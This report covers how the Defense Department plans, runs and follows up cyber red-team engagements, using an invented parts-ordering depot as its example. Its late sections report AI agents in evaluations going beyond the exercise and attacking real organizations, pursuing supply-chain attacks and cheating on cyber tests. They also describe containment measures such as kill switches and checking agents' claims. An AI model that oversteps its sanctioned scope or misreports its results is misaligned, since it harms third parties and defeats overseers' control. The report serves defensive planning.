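Trusted agents can stop the defenders from calling in emergency help, and they assist with planning and evaluation. They sign a non-disclosure agreement before the team tells them anything. They may not reveal when the operation starts or ends, which machines and accounts it involves, or what methods the team will use, unless an authorized person in their own chain of trusted agents agrees. Supervisors and exercise coordinators learn how the arrangement works and whom to contact.

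The department wants trusted agents at each part of the network that the operation touches, but having fewer agents makes it easier to keep the operation secret. If each agent independently had a 3% chance of accidentally revealing something, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with four agents (1 − 0.97^4) and about 31% with 12. The 3% is invented, but the risk grows quickly with the number of agents at any plausible figure.

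The program office settles on four people:

- A deputy to the authorizing official, who can withdraw permission.
- The security manager at the depot, who knows which machines must not fail.
- A manager at the organization that monitors the network for the depot, who can see the alarms but does not work on the watch floor.
- A manager in the cloud company's security department, who can prevent the company from cutting off the team's access as though it were a criminal's.

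The office might easily overlook the manager at the cloud company. Under the cloud memo, commercial firms may handle much of the monitoring and response, so the first people to spot the red team may not be government employees.

### Writing the rules of engagement

Cyber Command publishes standing ground rules for all red teams. The rules of engagement for each operation adapt these ground rules and cover the reports each side must give the other.

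Good rules define their terms. For a 2016 cyber defense exercise, NSA (2016) defined a denial-of-service attack as any activity by the attackers that degraded the performance of the defenders' machines, "whether deliberately or inadvertently." A reboot counted, and so would a scan that accidentally slowed a server. Without such a definition, the two sides could argue about whether the attackers had meant to do it. The NSA also required the attackers to be impartial, so if they tried a technique on one team of defenders, they had to make an honest attempt to try it on the rest. That rule makes sense for a scored contest between teams but would be pointless in a test of one ordering system.

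For the cloud system, the rules might look like this:

- The team may attack the ordering system, the accounts of the people who run it and the first depot's office network. It may not attack the cloud company's own equipment or other customers' data, because the contract gives no consent for that.
- The team may change dummy orders, which the program office has loaded for the purpose. This lets it demonstrate an effect on the mission without leaving a real squadron short of brake assemblies.
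- The team must telephone a trusted agent before doing anything likely to slow or restart a machine. The depot will still be filling real orders on its old system, over the same network.
- Any trusted agent can halt the test with one call, at any hour.
- If the team finds signs of another intruder, it stops and reports them. Nothing it could learn from the test is worth disturbing that evidence.

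### How preparation goes wrong

Defenders can learn of a test from a calendar entry or an unexplained request to leave a firewall port open, even if no one breaks a promise to keep it secret. The watch floor then puts its best people on shift, and the client learns how well the depot is defended when its defenders expect an attack. The office can reduce the risk by agreeing on a six-week window for three weeks of work and by keeping the dates out of shared calendars. It should also ask the defenders afterward, without blame, whether they had guessed. If they had, the detection result is of little use, but the weaknesses the team found are still real.

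A poorly drawn scope does more damage, because people may not notice it. Each exclusion usually has a reasonable explanation. For example, the depot's official may be busy and decline to take part, and the contract may not cover the contractor that sends out software updates. The team must then attack the cloud system from the open internet, which may be the hardest way in. If it fails, the program office can report that its system withstood a red team, even though the excluded routes were never tested. GAO found much the same problem in the weapon test that left out a contractor's corporate network.

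Before anyone fixes the scope, the office should ask the team how a real opponent would get in. The Defense Intelligence Agency's profiles of actual adversaries are a good place to start. If a likely route has to stay off limits, the office can have the team begin as though it had already got in that way. For example, it could give the team a clerk's account at the depot. The test would then show what an enemy could do with the account, but not how easily the enemy could steal it. The office should record each remaining exclusion and the name of the person who asked for it.

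The most dangerous mistake is to take a real intruder for the red team. If an analyst notices someone copying files, and a trusted agent who knows about the test wrongly says it is the red team, the intruder may be left to continue. The red team's activity reports to the DoD Cyber Defense Command should prevent this, but only if someone checks them.

The safeguard is to treat every alarm as real until someone matches it to the red team's log. The team keeps a running log of the addresses it is using, the machines it has touched and the times. A trusted agent checks the alarm against this log, out of the analysts' sight, while the analysts continue responding. If the entries match, the agent says nothing and steps in only if the defenders are about to do something disruptive, such as disconnecting the depot. If they don't match, the agent halts the test and tells the defenders that the intruder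 is not the red team.

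## Running an engagement and measuring the result

Once the program office has a team, permission and agreed limits, it must decide which enemy the team will imitate, where the team will start and what it will try to achieve. A poor choice can spoil the result. For example, a team that imitates a casual vandal will reveal little about how well the ordering system would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

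### From intelligence to a threat profile

A threat profile describes a particular opponent in enough detail for a red team to imitate that opponent. For the ordering system, the profile would cover who might want to interfere with aircraft parts and when, how that group usually gets in, how long it is willing to wait, and which tools it has or could build.

Intelligence agencies hold most of this information, but seldom in a form that testers can use. Since 2000, a joint office of DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency has tried to make it usable. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* reports that in fiscal 2025 the office's analysts gave test officials more than 75 briefings on cyber threats and reviewed the validated threat reports that guide the testing of individual programs. They also studied threats active at the time so that testers of the Patriot air-defense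 system's command network could copy current attack methods.

The red team then turns the profile into a plan. It lists the opponent's known methods and matches each one to a tool or technique of its own. Where it has no match, it should record the gap, because the engagement won't show whether the system can withstand that method. The team also drops habits that the opponent doesn't share, since they would test the defenders against a different kind of opponent. For example, a team imitating an opponent that moves slowly and avoids attention would not scan the whole network on its first morning.

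According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022, the agencies classify what they know about advanced adversaries so highly that assessment teams cannot make full use of it. This limits how closely the teams can imitate those adversaries. A profile also describes what an adversary has done before, and adversaries change, so it seems sensible to keep a few days free for attacks that the profile doesn't include.

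### Where the team starts and what it is after

A team can start outside the network, with only an internet connection, or inside it, with an account or machine the client provides. Testers call starting inside "assumed compromise."

Starting from outside tests the whole route, but it can use up all the available time. A team that spends two weeks failing to get in does not learn whether the defenders would notice an intruder who got in. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 judged that a persistent adversary is highly likely to get through any outer defense eventually, which is a good argument for starting inside when time is short. The program office has two weeks of covert work, so it lets the team attack from outside for the first five days. If the team has not gotten in by then, a trusted agent gives it a clerk's account.

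In fiscal 2025, DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program sponsored nine missions in which teams tested the physical security of military buildings, since a real intruder might also enter in person. DOT&E reports that the teams found weaknesses at multiple sites that allowed access to the networks inside.

Exercises and tests usually last only a week or two, so the program also runs much longer operations. In one in fiscal 2023, three red teams worked in several regions for about six months, with targets drawn from real intelligence. In such operations the teams look around quietly, gain access and then hand it to the teams that play the enemy in an exercise. By fiscal 2025, red teams were using access gained at one command to prepare attacks on others, as a patient enemy might.

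The objective should be an effect on the mission, with a threshold. For the ordering system, "delay a priority order by 24 hours" is a better objective than "gain administrator rights," which a team could achieve without showing that any squadron would suffer. With the threshold, the team knows when it has succeeded, and the defenders can still win after a break-in by keeping the delay under 24 hours.

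### The phases of an operation

Red-team operations tend to follow similar steps, although a team often has to go back one. The team studies the organization from a distance and then gains initial access, such as through one clerk's account. It makes sure it can return if it loses that access, and looks for accounts with more privileges. Next it moves through the network toward the objective. Finally it produces the intended effect, or shows that it could, then removes its tools, restores what it changed and lists anything it could not restore.

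Red teams often use stolen passwords and other credentials to get through the middle of this sequence. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* sorted vulnerabilities into 11 categories and found three more common in the department than the rest: weak handling of logins and credentials, badly configured software, and problems in how machines connect to the network. That year, red teams used stolen credentials to move across networks, gain higher privileges and take important information at will.

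Defenders also have particular trouble with movement inside the network, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021, which drew on exercises held between fiscal 2014 and 2020. An intruder using a clerk's password looks much like the clerk, so an alarm may have nothing obviously wrong to detect.

Red teams often have to stop before causing the final effect, especially in exercises, where a real shutdown would ruin the training. Instead, the team proves that it could have caused the damage, a specialist works out how that damage would have affected the mission, and the exercise controllers write the consequences into the scenario. In fiscal 2025, commands remained wary of riskier effects but allowed controlled, low-impact ones.

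Throughout an engagement, the team has to keep its activity distinguishable from a real intrusion, mainly through a running log that trusted agents check. Red teams traditionally compiled these logs by hand, which makes gaps likely when the team is busy. DOT&E has been funding tools that record actions automatically. Such tools are increasingly needed because red teams are getting better at disguise. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E supported a tool that alters the recognizable traces of a team's software so that virus scanners miss it. Because defenders then cannot recognize the software by those traces, the team should record a digital fingerprint of every file it leaves behind. Defenders should treat any file that matches none of the fingerprints as hostile.

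### What to measure

Suppose the team logs in with a clerk's account at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 3 p.m. on Wednesday an analyst notices an odd login, and two hours later the defenders disable the account. But the team has a second account, which the defenders don't find until 11 a.m. on Friday. On Thursday morning the team cuts a dummy order from 400 brake assemblies to 40. A clerk spots the change and corrects it six hours later. The depot then needs until the following Tuesday to check that every other order is sound.

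| Measure | Result at the depot | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access gained | Two accounts, with power to change orders | Counting accounts says little about what they allow |
| Time to detection | 54 hours from the first login | Leaving out attacks that nobody detected |
| Time to containment | 44 hours from detection until the team had no way to act | Stopping the clock when defenders close the first account |
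| Mission effect | One order wrong for six hours, short of the 24-hour objective | Assuming that the dummy order would have had the same effect as a real one |
| Recovery | Normal, trusted service on Tuesday | Stopping the clock when the system is running, before anyone has checked its data |

The measured containment time depends heavily on when the office stops the clock. If the office had stopped it when the defenders closed the first account, it would have recorded containment in two hours, and the depot's defenders would have seemed 22 times as fast as they were.

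If an office averages detection times for only the attacks that defenders detected, it will understate how long detection takes. Suppose defenders detect one of four ten-day operations after two hours and miss the other three. The average by this method is two hours. An accurate report would give the detection time as two hours for one operation and "more than ten days" for the other three.

Assessors get to observe recovery less often than any other measure. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E saw very few cases. Some organizations had no timetable for recovering, and others needed longer than the exercise lasted. Most exercises also barred red teams from causing major damage, so there was nothing to recover from.

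An increase in reported incidents can be a sign of improvement. Personnel on Navy ships reported more cyber incidents during red team attacks in fiscal 2025. DOT&E attributes the increase to a team of defenders embedded on the ships and to responses planned in advance. Personnel were apparently noticing and reporting more of what the red teams did.

### What a few attempts can prove

If a red team tries five times to break into the ordering system and fails every time, the program office still has too few trials to call the system secure.

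Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five attempts, p is about 45%. A system that 45% of attacks succeed against would still withstand five in a row about one time in 20, so five failures cannot rule out a success rate that high. Thirty failures in a row would lower the limit to about 9.5%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 attempts, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Few red teams will make that many serious attempts on one system.

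One success in one attempt is just as imprecise about frequency, because the matching lower limit on the success rate is only 5%.

Even these limits are too optimistic if the attempts aren't independent, and they usually aren't. A team that fails five times because it lacks the same tool has made closer to one attempt than five. The defenders and the team also learn between attempts. The limits apply only to that team, working under the same rules for the same amount of time. A better team might succeed however many times a mediocre one has failed, which is why the department's own doubts about its red teams matter so much.

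### What the Cyber Assessment Program has found

Congress set up the Cyber Assessment Program in fiscal 2003 to examine whether commands and services could carry out their missions under cyberattack. DOT&E keeps the detailed results classified but publishes a summary every year.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Defenses | Red teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44, including six long operations | Very few rapid detections followed by an effective response | None could routinely match an advanced state |
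| 2021 | 45 | Red teams struggled where trained staff actively defended well-designed networks | Stretched thin; long operations were really part-time |
| 2022 | 49 | Better against low- and mid-level threats | A "large gap" between them and advanced attackers |
| 2023 | 50 | Better at the perimeter, often weak inside it | Many experienced operators had left |
| 2025 | 72 | Access was harder for red teams to gain and keep | Still in need of more people and better tools |

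During exercises, the program assessed how attacks affected missions 12 times in fiscal 2019 and only 16 times in fiscal 2025. Much of the rest of the growth in the number of assessments came from other work, such as assessing the department's own offensive weapons and new technologies. The commands in the table are not a random sample, and some have been through several rounds of testing and repair.

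Defenses seem to have improved. Red teams reported in fiscal 2025 that access was harder to gain and keep. That could mean that the defenders were better or that the teams were worse, which is plausible because they had lost experienced operators. Stronger evidence comes from fiscal 2022, when red teams at two or more commands could not penetrate or move around the headquarters networks even when given access. At US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, DOT&E observed measurable improvement in fiscal 2025 in how defenders combined warnings from several networks.

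Much of the credit may belong to "zero trust," an approach that assumes intruders are already inside the network and checks every request for data. DOT&E found in fiscal 2022 that even partial versions helped if skilled defenders ran them. By the end of fiscal 2023, it had still not seen a complete version, and red teams that got past the perimeter that year generally succeeded.

Zero trust also does little against radio attacks, in which a transmission carries malicious data into a system through its antenna. The data might disrupt the system directly or reach the internal wiring that connects the controls of an aircraft, ship or vehicle. DOT&E gave much the same warning the year before the disruptions of fiscal 2023. It has paid particular attention to the transponders that help forces tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. After two years of collecting data on what happens when the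 transponders fail or give false information, it developed a way to reproduce the effects safely in aircraft flying in exercises. In fiscal 2025 it moved on to the data links that military and civil aircraft use.

### Why red teams fall short of real attackers

In fiscal 2019 several certified red teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively, and their certification was in doubt. Most teams operated at the level of a moderate threat or below. This weakness also affected tests of new equipment. DOT&E monitored more than 60 cybersecurity tests of 36 programs that year, and in most of them the simulated enemy was much weaker than an advanced state.

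Two years later, DOT&E compared what intelligence agencies knew about advanced attackers with what red teams could do. The teams most often lacked time on the network, good tools, up-to-date methods, realistic rules of engagement and a plan that covered the whole attack. More money would help more with the tools than with the rules of engagement, because commanders choose those rules and, according to DOT&E, have tended to put their other training goals first.

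People are the hardest part of a red team to replace. During the pandemic, private companies began offering the best operators remote work as well as higher pay. By fiscal 2023 the teams had lost many of their mid-level and most senior operators over several years, and DOT&E expected the recovery to take many more. DOT&E has an interest in reporting these losses because it helps pay for red teams and asks for more money for them nearly every year, but it had no obvious reason to invent a problem that left it with fewer teams to use.

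Staff cuts at the office in May 2025 added to the strain. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth justified them by citing an internal review that found redundant and nonessential work there. The Cyber Assessment Program lost half its positions before regaining most of them. Its staff mainly plan, fund and oversee assessments, because the services own most of the red teams. The immediate risk was therefore fewer or worse-planned assessments rather than fewer red team operators.

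The program's 72 assessments in fiscal 2025 do not show that the cuts were harmless, because the fiscal year was nearly eight months old when the order came and much of the work was already done or planned. DOT&E says in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that it will study the effect of recent reductions in the testing workforce, including gaps in expertise. The fiscal 2026 figures will be the first to cover a full year after the cuts.

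### AI as the attacker

The assumption that expert attackers are scarce, which was reasonable in a threat profile until recently, now looks out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

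The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy. Its designers did not plant a way in, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. But according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models each broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

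Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test network as that of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. Its goal was to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research section, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The models worked out how to do this by forming and testing theories about the network, building or repairing tools as they went. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

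Several conditions made the attack easier. The models' safeguards against misuse were off. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One important Windows defense was disabled because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A router configuration error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break in to reach. They therefore effectively started inside the network, as in an assumed-compromise test, but without a login. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of the simulation will test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

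GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The same calculation as before puts the 95% lower limit on its success rate at about 78%, but only for this network under these conditions. The test covers only one of the five measures in the depot example, which is access. It had no defenders, so it could not measure detection or containment. It also did not show any effect on a mission, because a stolen password has none until someone uses it.

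Other tests suggest that the models still have limits. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top, "elite" category. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also cautioned that Zero Energy did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the centre still advised treating cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

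The same advice makes sense for threat profiles. A hostile group would have trouble using OpenAI's models this way while OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring work. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that this lag might not hold for the latest gains in ability. If it does, groups with modest budgets could have attackers as good as GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027. Red teams should probably start imitating such groups now, since a system the department is buying today will still be in service then.

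### AI as the red team's tool

AI could also relieve the shortage of red teamers. In fiscal 2019 DOT&E thought the most promising near-term approach was to combine human judgment with automation. By fiscal 2025 it was working on AI-enhanced tools for red teams and on automated data collection. In October 2024 its staff joined an event at a Navy research center in Crane, Indiana, that paired attacking and defending AI tools.

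An AI attacker is perhaps most useful because it can repeat an attack many times. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 30 runs would cost about $5,000, so a program office could afford enough attempts to bring the upper limit below 10%. The office would need a copy of the ordering system, because 30 attacks on the live one would interfere with one another and with the depot's work. A human team should still attack the system too, because all 30 runs of one model share the same blind spots.

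AI may be especially well suited to purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together. The attackers show how they got in, the defenders fix the problem, and the attackers try again. The Cyber Assessment Program used this method at several commands in fiscal 2025, and some fixes followed almost immediately. An AI agent could repeat the same attack after every fix while the human red teamers looked for new ways in. The office would learn whether each fix worked, but not how quickly unsuspecting defenders would have noticed the attack.

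### Rules of engagement for AI agents

An AI agent may disobey a rule such as "do not attack the cloud company's equipment", which a human red teamer would nearly always follow. During a routine cyber evaluation covering seven models and 122 runs, AISI discovered that agents had gone beyond the exercise and taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target gets from someone else. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

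In the depot example, an agent that behaved this way might attack the contractor that sends out software updates, which is outside the agreed scope. So the equipment has to enforce the limits. The agent should run on machines that can reach only the systems it may attack, with accounts that expire when the test ends. A person should approve any step that could slow a machine or change an order. The trusted agents also need a switch that cuts the AI agent's connection, because it could also ignore an instruction to stop.

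AI agents also strain the department's tool approval process, which relies on someone examining a team's tools beforehand. An agent that writes new programs during an attack, as the models did on Zero Energy, uses tools that nobody has examined. The official responsible for the ordering system could reasonably ask for a trial on a copy of it, and also insist that a human red teamer read any new code before it runs on the real system.

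The team should check the agent's successes as well. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an agent's report that it changed an order is not enough. Someone should check whether the order changed, then use the log to trace what the agent did. If the agent exploited a mistake in the test setup, as the models did with the router in Zero Energy, the program office needs to know whether the real system has the same mistake.

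## Reporting the findings and getting them fixed

The red team has left, and the depot's dummy order is back at 400 brake assemblies. The ordering system hasn't changed, so a real intruder could still do what the team did. Someone has to tell the right people, get the weaknesses fixed and check that the fixes work. Auditors found in 2012 and again in 2020 that the Department of Defense often failed to do this.

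### From the report to the reset

As soon as the engagement ends, the red team reports to the organization that requested it. That organization belongs to a "component", such as a military service, a combatant command or a defense agency. Each component must have a chief information security officer who tracks red-team findings and the response to them. The officer reports on both to Cyber Command, the DoD Cyber Defense Command, the NSA, the component's own leaders and the combatant commanders concerned, and to DOT&E when required.

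The organization then writes a plan of actions and milestones, in which it states how and when it will correct the findings. The Department of Defense doesn't specify the plan's contents any further in the Instruction. In 2012, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General judged such plans against eight elements required by the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies. The entries below are invented for the depot.

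| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness and severity | One supervisor can change an approved order alone; high |
| Responsible party | Program manager for the ordering system |
| Funding needed | $60,000 for a software change |
| Completion date | June 30 |
| Milestones | Design by April 15, trial version by May 31, retest by June 30 |
| Changes to milestones | Trial version moved from May 15 at the contractor's request |
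| Source | Red-team engagement in March |
| Status | Open; temporary check on changed orders since March 20 |

Components must also document whether they have remediated each vulnerability (corrected it), mitigated it (reduced the harm it could do) or accepted it (chosen to live with the risk). The program manager can remediate the weakness in the table by making the system require a second supervisor's approval for any change. Until that works, the depot mitigates the weakness by sending all its supervisors a list of changed orders every 12 hours. This should expose a false order before it causes the 24-hour delay that the office set as its threshold, though it won't stop an intruder.

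Accepting a risk needs more care than it usually gets. Suppose the depot's authorizing official accepts the live network socket in the warehouse because staff sometimes need it. This is reasonable only if the network encrypts passwords. The official should record that condition, because someone might turn the encryption off years later without knowing that it makes the socket safe.

Cyber Command oversees the reporting of findings and repairs. It also works with the DoD Cyber Defense Command and the components on a process for tracking repairs "until resolved."

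The organization also has to reset its network. During the engagement, the depot's defenders blocked the red team's internet addresses and noted how to identify its software. They must remove the blocks, destroy the notes and tell the DoD Cyber Defense Command that they have finished. Otherwise they could stop the next exercise just by recognizing the team. They can keep an alarm that goes off when someone changes an approved order, since it would also catch an enemy. The reset should come before any retest, because a failed connection from a blocked address doesn't show whether the repair worked.

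### Two ways to write a finding

Here is an invented finding, written badly:

> The ordering system has weak access controls and poor password protection. Severity: high. The depot should follow department policy and give its staff more training.

And here is the same finding, written well:

> An intruder with one supervisor's password can change an approved order, and the depot's office network exposes those passwords. From a clerk's computer, the team read a supervisor's password that the network carried unencrypted. On Thursday morning it logged in as the supervisor and cut a dummy order from 400 brake assemblies to 40. The system did not ask for a second approval or raise an alarm, and a clerk noticed the change six hours later. The team did not test whether anyone would notice a smaller change. The program manager can fix the approval rule, and the depot's network manager can encrypt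 the traffic. Both repairs are necessary because encryption would not stop an intruder from tricking a supervisor into revealing a password. Repeating the attack from the clerk's computer would test the encryption, and logging in with a supervisor's password to try to change an approved dummy order would test the approval rule.

Everything in the short version is true, but it doesn't explain what to repair, who should do it or how to tell when the repair is complete. In 2012, the auditors found similar faults in real reports by the Navy's red team, which had used a template of generic recommendations because it thought this was more efficient. The team's report on the strike group of the carrier USS George H.W. Bush had ten recommendations but no findings specific to the carrier.

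The commander of the Navy's cyber forces agreed to fix the reports but pointed out that red teams see a network as an adversary does, so their recommendations don't account for the whole enterprise. That is a good reason to let the system's owner choose the repair, but the red team should still describe the weakness precisely, because it understands the weakness best.

### The 2012 audit

The auditors reviewed six assessments by four red teams, from the NSA, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. The assessed organizations had not corrected or mitigated 15 of 59 vulnerabilities. None of the organizations had properly tracked or reported its vulnerabilities. Several considered the assessment an internal matter that required no further reporting.

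The problems went unfixed for ordinary reasons. Some people assumed a colleague had fixed them, and others had never heard of them. In other cases there was no money, nobody could find a solution, or the rule was hard to enforce. At Kirtland Air Force Base, for example, the 377th Air Base Wing had given its people extra training on concealing their badges outdoors, but the training didn't work.

The Kansas National Guard's headquarters corrected only five of its ten vulnerabilities in ten months. The Air Force red team had briefed the chief information officer instead of writing a report, so the head of the communications branch did not know that one finding concerned diagrams of a secret network, which were stored in a shared folder on an unclassified network.

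At Kirtland the red team did write a report, but it included only 14 of the 28 findings from its briefing. Its commander had not considered the others significant enough to include. One omitted finding was that the wing had stored information from the secret network on the unclassified network.

An Army program office for information systems had fixed one of its three vulnerabilities. The people responsible for tracking them had left, and the office wrote its plan of actions and milestones only after the auditors visited, more than a year after the red team's assessment.

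### The 2020 audit

In its *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020), the Inspector General's office (DoD OIG) checked vulnerabilities from the audit eight years earlier, along with newer ones that red teams had found in command exercises, operational tests and assessments of individual agencies. It made recommendations to US Southern Command, US Strategic Command, the program office for the Amphibious Combat Vehicle and the Defense Forensics and Biometrics Agency.

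Components had again fixed some vulnerabilities, partly fixed others and left the rest unfixed, often without including them in a plan. The public summary omits the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the share left unfixed had changed since 2012. The best clue is Southern Command's response, which included evidence of work on 19 of 41 vulnerabilities.

The auditors found that components had left vulnerabilities unfixed because they had not assessed how the vulnerabilities could affect their missions, had not made funding for repairs a priority and had not shared the red teams' reports with everyone who needed them. The department also had no organization in charge of repairs and no process for holding components accountable.

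DoD OIG made 14 recommendations. It asked the Secretary of Defense to put an organization in charge of looking for weaknesses that recurred across the department and making sure that components ranked repairs by risk and sent reports to the right people. Other recommendations covered the red teams' staffing, training and tools. DoD OIG also asked the four organizations to fix their high-risk vulnerabilities at once and put any they couldn't fix into a plan.

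Management mostly agreed with the recommendations. The Secretary's representative accepted every recommendation addressed to the Secretary but said the department would draw on two assessments that Congress had already ordered. The vehicle program promised a plan by the end of February 2020. The biometrics agency neither agreed nor disagreed with its recommendation, which was closed after the agency produced records of regular wireless scans. The auditors kept the other 13 open until they saw proof of action.

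### What the Instruction changed

Parts of the Instruction follow the 2020 recommendations almost word for word. The table matches the causes from both audits with the new duties.

| Cause | Duty under the Instruction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Components did not assess the effect on missions (2020) | Use a risk-based process to assess it | Finding people who can do the assessment |
| Repairs lacked money or priority (both) | Rank high-risk repairs for funding | No new money, and little help for lesser risks |
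| Reports did not reach the people who had to act (both) | Deliver findings to everyone in the component responsible for repairs | Contractors and other components can still be missed |
| Nobody was in charge of getting repairs made (2020) | One security officer per component tracks them, and Cyber Command oversees the reporting | The officer may not control the budget |
| No process held components to account (2020) | Document and report every decision to accept, mitigate or remediate | No deadline or penalty |
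| Staff assumed that someone else had made the repair (2012) | Submit reports so that repairs can be validated | No required method of validation |
| Staff had no solution, or could not enforce one (2012) | Work with the NSA, Cyber Command and others on repairs | Some problems have no cheap or quick solution |

The Instruction helps most when findings go unfixed because of confusion, and least when the cause is a lack of money or competing priorities. A commander with one qualified engineer may have to choose between encrypting the depot's traffic and keeping its old ordering system running, and a better tracking system won't relieve that shortage of staff. A commander can also accept a risk indefinitely, as long as someone documents the decision.

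The lack of a deadline matters more than it did in 2020. DoW OIG (2026), the same office under its newer name, warned in June 2026 that adversaries can now attack a known weakness within hours. A repair due in three months therefore offers little reassurance unless a temporary safeguard is already working.

### The record since 2024

No public audit has yet tested whether components fix the problems red teams find more reliably under the Instruction. DoD OIG still lists four of the 14 recommendations from 2020 as open on a public tracking site. One is for Southern Command to deal with its unmitigated vulnerabilities. The others concern the number and staffing of red teams, their training standards and their basic tools. The recommendations to put someone in charge of fixes are no longer listed as open, presumably because the Instruction satisfied the auditors.

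Two audits of a different program suggest the old habits persist. Congress had ordered the department to look for cyber vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure, including the control systems that run power and water on bases. These assessments left the components with much the same task as cyber red team engagements under the Instruction, although they were not such engagements and most or all were finished before the Instruction took effect.

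DoD OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2025) found that the Navy had made minimal progress in fixing vulnerabilities. Officials could not produce documents to support some of the repairs they described, and they didn't know the status of other vulnerabilities. The Navy had never clearly established who owned the affected systems. The auditors recommended that the Navy hold the commands and system owners accountable, but the Secretary of the Navy did not comment on the recommendations before the report came out.

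The Air Force did better. DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026) found progress at the five bases auditors visited, but all five lacked staff with the expertise to fix some of the vulnerabilities. The Air Force's civil engineering center had also assumed that assessors included other organizations' systems by mistake. It began notifying most of those systems' owners only after the auditors raised the matter, although the last assessment had ended in September 2021. The Air Force promised to finish notifying them by the end of 2026.

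DoW OIG reported in June 2026 that 35 of 41 recommendations on managing vulnerabilities and software updates were closed, across 12 reports since 2019, including the 2020 audit. This record looks better than the cases above, but an organization can close a recommendation by adopting a process and still leave the next set of vulnerabilities unrepaired.

### When a finding is closed

A signed statement is the weakest evidence that a vulnerability has been fixed. At one Air Force base, a security manager had reported some vulnerabilities as fixed, but auditors found that they were still present.

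An installed update is better evidence, and a scan can confirm that it removed a known software flaw, though a scan can't test the depot's new approval rule. Even a repair that works can leave the attacker's route open. For example, if the depot starts encrypting its traffic, an intruder who has already copied a supervisor's password can still log in unless the depot also changes its passwords.

The department requires components to validate that their repairs work, but the Instruction does not mention a retest. The owner should insist on one for a serious finding. A tester should start where the red team started and repeat its steps. But if the encryption works, the tester will be unable to steal the password, and the attack will end before it tests the approval rule. So the tester should also start with a supervisor's password and try to change the order.

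The tester should then try a few obvious variations. The repaired system may refuse to reduce an order from 400 to 40 but still let one supervisor cancel the order and enter a new one, or have the parts sent to the wrong base. Supervisors also need a way to correct real mistakes, or staff will soon find a way around the rule.

A failed attack doesn't always mean that a vulnerability has been fixed. During the 2012 audit, the Navy's red team tried to reassess the USS Enterprise remotely while the carrier was at sea, but couldn't because the testers needed to be on board. The auditors rightly did not count the ship's vulnerabilities as fixed.

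Red teams don't have time to retest every repair. If the original report is clear enough, another competent tester who didn't make the repair can follow its steps to check it. The red team can then concentrate on the most dangerous attack routes.

### Who should see the findings

An attacker could use a good red-team report as instructions. The plan of actions and milestones may be even more useful to an enemy, because it lists the weaknesses that remain and when they are due to be fixed. A central collection of these plans would be an obvious target for spies.

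The Army and Air Force teams in the 2012 audit agreed not to release some reports beyond the organizations they had assessed, to keep outsiders from learning about the weaknesses. Secrecy may also make commanders more willing to invite a red team, since few people want their failures reported to headquarters.

But the secrecy kept cyber defenders elsewhere in the department from checking for the same weaknesses, and nobody could see which problems were common. In the example, six depots will use the same ordering system. If the first depot keeps its report to itself, the other five may have the same faulty approval rule without knowing it.

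The Department of Defense now favors sharing red team findings, but only with named offices and the people responsible for repairs. That seems the right default, because an enemy may find a weakness without the report, while the owner of another system that shares it may not. Sharing also becomes less risky as repairs proceed, since a stolen report is much less useful to an enemy once the weakness is fixed.

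The program office can reduce the risk further by writing two versions of the report. People who must make or check the repairs get the full version. The other five depots get a short notice within a day or two. It describes the faulty approval rule and the temporary check on changed orders, but leaves out the first depot's name, its network addresses and the steps of the attack. A clever reader could still work out some of the attack from the notice, so it should go only to people who can act on it.

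## How AI decision-support systems fail, and what a cyber red team would catch

A red team that broke into the depot's ordering system could change the number of brake assemblies on an order. With the same access to a system that recommends targets, it could change a set of coordinates. But a targeting system can also produce wrong coordinates when nobody has broken in, and a cyber red team normally has no reason to look for that.

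### The parts of a system

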